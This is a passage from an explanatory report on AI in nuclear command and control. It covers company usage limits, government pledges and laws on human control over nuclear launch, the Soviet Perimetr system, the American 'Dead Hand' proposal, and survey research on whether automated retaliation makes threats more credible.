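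Neither of Anthropic's exclusions specifically addressed nuclear command. A rule against fully autonomous weapons would presumably cover a machine that launched nuclear missiles by itself, but it would allow a model to summarise warning reports or draft strike options for a president. The companies' public conditions therefore do not cover most of the seriously proposed nuclear uses.

A government can also turn to another supplier, or use a model with freely available weights that no company can withdraw. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic's model gave the company some bargaining power, but it also gives governments a reason to avoid suppliers that set conditions. If the only condition left is that the use is lawful, the limits on nuclear AI depend on what governments have written into law or promised one another.

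### Pledges, laws and votes

Governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of a machine that decides to launch nuclear weapons. Their promises differ in how much of the process before and after that decision they cover:

| Commitment | Made by | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy that a later government can change |
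| Joint statement, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | United States | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
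| White paper, November 2025 | China | "Relevant weapons systems" | National policy |

In the Biden–Xi statement, China made a commitment specifically about nuclear weapons for the first time. The statement covers less than the 2022 commitments because it leaves out the information that leads to a decision. A year later, China's white paper returned to the country's older, broader wording, which Saalman takes as a sign that Chinese policy is ambiguous and could change. "Relevant weapons systems" could include nuclear ones, so the change in wording isn't necessarily a retreat, but China has not explained which systems it means.

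It is now also unclear whether the American promise of 2022 still applies, because the Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025. Nobody has explicitly withdrawn the promise, and General Cotton repeated it to the Senate in March 2025.

American law only partly restricts AI in nuclear-weapon systems. Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, as recorded by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checking that orders are genuine and requiring a person to act before the forces carry out a president's decision. Encode, the campaign group that helped draft the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

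Bills in Congress have gone further. One from 2023 would have banned the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but it did not become law. A Senate bill would class any Pentagon use of AI related to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Such a category would have the advantage of covering support tools as well as launch decisions. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put strong limits on military AI into the annual defence bill for 2027, which was still before Congress in early December 2026.

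Progress in multilateral forums has been slower. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Well over 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. In 2024, a separate series of conferences on responsible military AI produced a document that includes a provision on human control over nuclear use. Sixty-three countries endorsed it, but China and India did not.

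Conditions for diplomacy worsened in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February. In May, the five-yearly conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. In September, Shanahan hoped that a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi would start turning the 2024 statement into practical measures. In November, Perry World House wrote that governments had still made no formal commitments to give up AI-controlled launch. It sees AI as a more promising subject for nuclear agreements than most, partly because negotiators could refer to commercial standards and testing methods that are already public, without revealing secret programmes.

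### What "human control" leaves open

Suppose software receives data from every warning sensor, removes any alarm it classifies as false and sends the rest to a commander, who advises the president on whether to launch. This arrangement satisfies the Biden–Xi statement because the president, a person, makes the decision. Whether it satisfies the 2022 commitments depends on whether removing an alarm is "critical to informing" the decision, and on whether someone who never sees the removed alarms controls their removal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the governments that have promised human control have not agreed on such details.

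For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while American nuclear policy uses the stricter language of human control. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the conventional rule, argues that constant control is unrealistic because nobody supervises a guided missile all the way to its target. Aircraft and other systems that can carry either type of weapon add another difficulty, because an opponent watching one would not know which rule applied.

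The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For example, a rule might let software rank alarms but never delete them, or require a person to telephone a sensor site before raising the alert level. Such rules are easier to follow and train for than the broad principle, but another country would still struggle to verify them.

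The promises also leave open when a person has to decide. A leader could approve a set of responses in peacetime and let a machine carry them out during an attack. A person would have made the decision, but perhaps years earlier and without knowing what would happen in the meantime.

### Deliberately automating retaliation

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimetr, which was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985. The leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

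According to *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 history by the journalist David Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimetr and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimetr was still in service.

Perimetr's defenders argue that it made nuclear war less likely. A leader who fears that an attack will prevent retaliation has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. With Perimetr switched on, the same leader could wait to see whether the warning was real. The system also needed evidence of explosions, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. But an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might have looked like an attack, and only the officers in the bunker could have questioned it.

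In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, select a response that the president had approved beforehand and direct the forces to carry it out. They repeated the proposal in 2024.

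The proposal met strong opposition, even from people who wanted much more AI in the armed forces. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Critics also noted that American submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so a president doesn't need a machine to respond within minutes. Perimetr waited for explosions, but a system that acted on warning alone could start a war over a false alarm.

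These replies are weaker for a country without secure submarines. They also don't address a different reason for automation, which is to make a threat more believable. An opponent who compares only expected losses will give way if

p × L > V

where p is the chance that resisting will lead to a nuclear strike, L is what the opponent would lose in the strike and V is the value of what is in dispute. If L is 1,000 times V, a chance of just over 0.1 per cent is enough. But an opponent may think that even this is too high, because a leader who ordered the strike would face retaliation and might lose their nerve. An automatic system can't lose its nerve, so it could raise p.

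Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again*, using preregistered survey experiments on one sample of British members of parliament and two of the British public. Participants considered a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and made nuclear threats. The researchers varied whether Russia would carry out the threat through an automated launch system. Automation could make the threat more credible and participants more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger because it gives an aggressive government a reason to automate.

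Including legislators makes the result more relevant than a survey of the public alone would be, but neither group faced a real attack or had days to look for a way out. Participants were also told that the system was automatic. A real government would have to convince its opponent of this without revealing how to disable the system, and the opponent might suspect a hidden off switch. The Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret, so it gained none of this bargaining advantage.
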